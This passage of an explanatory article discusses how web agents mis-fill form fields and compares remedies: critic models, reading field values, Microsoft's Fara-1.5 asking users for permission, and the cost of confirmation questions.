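| CGI prompt with a 32-billion-parameter model | 41.2% | 32.5% |
| CGI prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model | 39.9% | 29.2% |
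| GUI-Critic-R1, trained on phone tasks | 36.1% | 32.4% |
| OpenCUA scoring | 41.0% | 32.4% |
| SE-WSM scoring | 40.9% | 29.7% |

All five of the other methods made Gemini slightly or considerably worse on average. A checker that rejects good actions can do more harm than good, especially when the agent is already fairly capable. The new critic makes two calls of its own at each step, one for the record and one for the review, and a rejected action adds another call to the agent. The success rates do not show how many of the prevented mistakes were misreadings.

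The critic sees the same screenshot as the agent, so it may misread the same things. What matters is how often it is wrong in the cases where the agent is already wrong:

chance that both misread = chance that the agent misreads × chance that the critic misreads when the agent has

Suppose the agent and the critic would each misread 20% of hints on their own. If their errors are unrelated, they will both misread the same hint 4% of the time. If the critic makes the same mistake in 80% of the cases where the agent does, that rises to 16%, and the critic catches only a fifth of the agent's errors. Their errors can overlap because a word that is too faint in the screenshot is faint for both models, and models with similar training may expect the same answer.

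The critic can also miss a skipped field. If the agent leaves the City field empty and proposes a click on the Postcode field, the red cross lands in the right place, and the critic could approve the click without considering the city. The critic's record might then list the city as complete, and the agent would read this at the next step.

A checker would be more independent if it had different evidence, such as the field's value, an enlarged crop of the field or the user's original address.

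### Asking the user

The user can also check the agent's work. Microsoft's Fara-1.5, a family of small web agents, learned when to ask for help. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fara-1.5* that the right behaviour depends on whether the user has supplied the task details and personal information and has given permission for the final step. If the user writes only "Please book me a flight", the agent should ask for the missing details, fill them in and request permission before submitting. If the user has supplied everything and written "Submit it", the agent should finish without stopping.

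During training, a simulated user answered the agent's questions, and Awadallah and colleagues discarded runs in which the agent invented information it should have asked for. They also built six imitation websites, including an email service and a calendar, where the agent could practise sending and booking without real consequences. They compared each site's database before and after a run. Such a comparison would expose an order that lacked a city even if the agent reported success, but only a site's owner can see its database.

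Fara-7B always stopped before an irreversible step and left it to the user. The newer Fara-1.5 can take the step after getting permission, and people in Microsoft's internal studies found it smoother to use and easier to control. Its nine-billion-parameter version completed 63.4% of the tasks on a web benchmark, compared with about 34% for Fara-7B. Fara-1.5 also had better training data and a newer base model, so this gain does not show how much asking for permission helps.

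An agent asks for a missing value only if it knows that the value is missing. If the user has not given a city and the agent mistakes the grey placeholder "London" for an entry, it will not ask for one. The user could still catch the error when the agent asks for permission, but if the agent writes "I am ready to send your parcel to London", the user will probably agree. The request should show the values that the harness has read from the form, so that the user sees "City: (empty)".

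Each question interrupts the user, and the agent can do nothing until the user answers. Gao found that extra confirmation steps made tasks longer for agents too, although the experiment did not measure how many harmful actions confirmation might prevent. A rough rule is that a question is worth asking if:

chance of an error × chance that the user notices it × cost of the error > cost of asking

Suppose that 1% of orders contain an error, that each uncaught error means a lost parcel costing £30, and that users would notice half of the errors if asked to confirm the order. Asking then saves an average of 15 pence per order. If answering takes 20 seconds and the user's time is worth £15 an hour, asking costs about 8 pence, so it is worthwhile. Asking before a harmless search would waste the user's time. Users who are asked too often may also start approving without reading, which makes them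 less likely to notice an error.

### The remedies on the delivery form

An agent can get the City field wrong in four ways. It may skip the field because of the grey hint, replace a real "London" with an old "Leeds", accept "Londonderry" by pressing Tab, or type the city into the Postcode field. The table shows which remedies should catch each error. Its entries are inferences from how the remedies work, because nobody has tested them together on such a form.

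| Remedy | Hint taken for an entry | Real entry replaced | "Londonderry" accepted | City typed in the wrong field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the value before deciding | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Move the hint outside the field | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Mark the field as required | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Train the agent to observe first | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Read the City field after typing | No, because the agent types nothing | Only if the result is "LondonLeeds" | Yes | Yes |
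| Compare the whole form with the user's address | Yes | Only if the address is current | Yes | Yes |
| Have a critic review the screenshot | Perhaps not | Perhaps | Perhaps | Usually |
| Show the user the stored values | If the user notices | If the user notices | If the user notices | If the user notices |

On an ordinary web page, the harness could read the form's values before the agent starts and again before it submits the form. The first reading protects existing text, and the second catches skipped fields and typing errors. The two readings cover all four errors with little overhead, provided the agent acts on the values it receives and has the right address.

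If the same form appears in a remote desktop window, neither reading is possible. The browser on the remote machine will still enforce a required field, but only the delivery company can add that rule. The agent can try to select the text in the field, zoom in on it, or ask the user to look. Asking is probably worth the interruption when the agent cannot call the parcel back.
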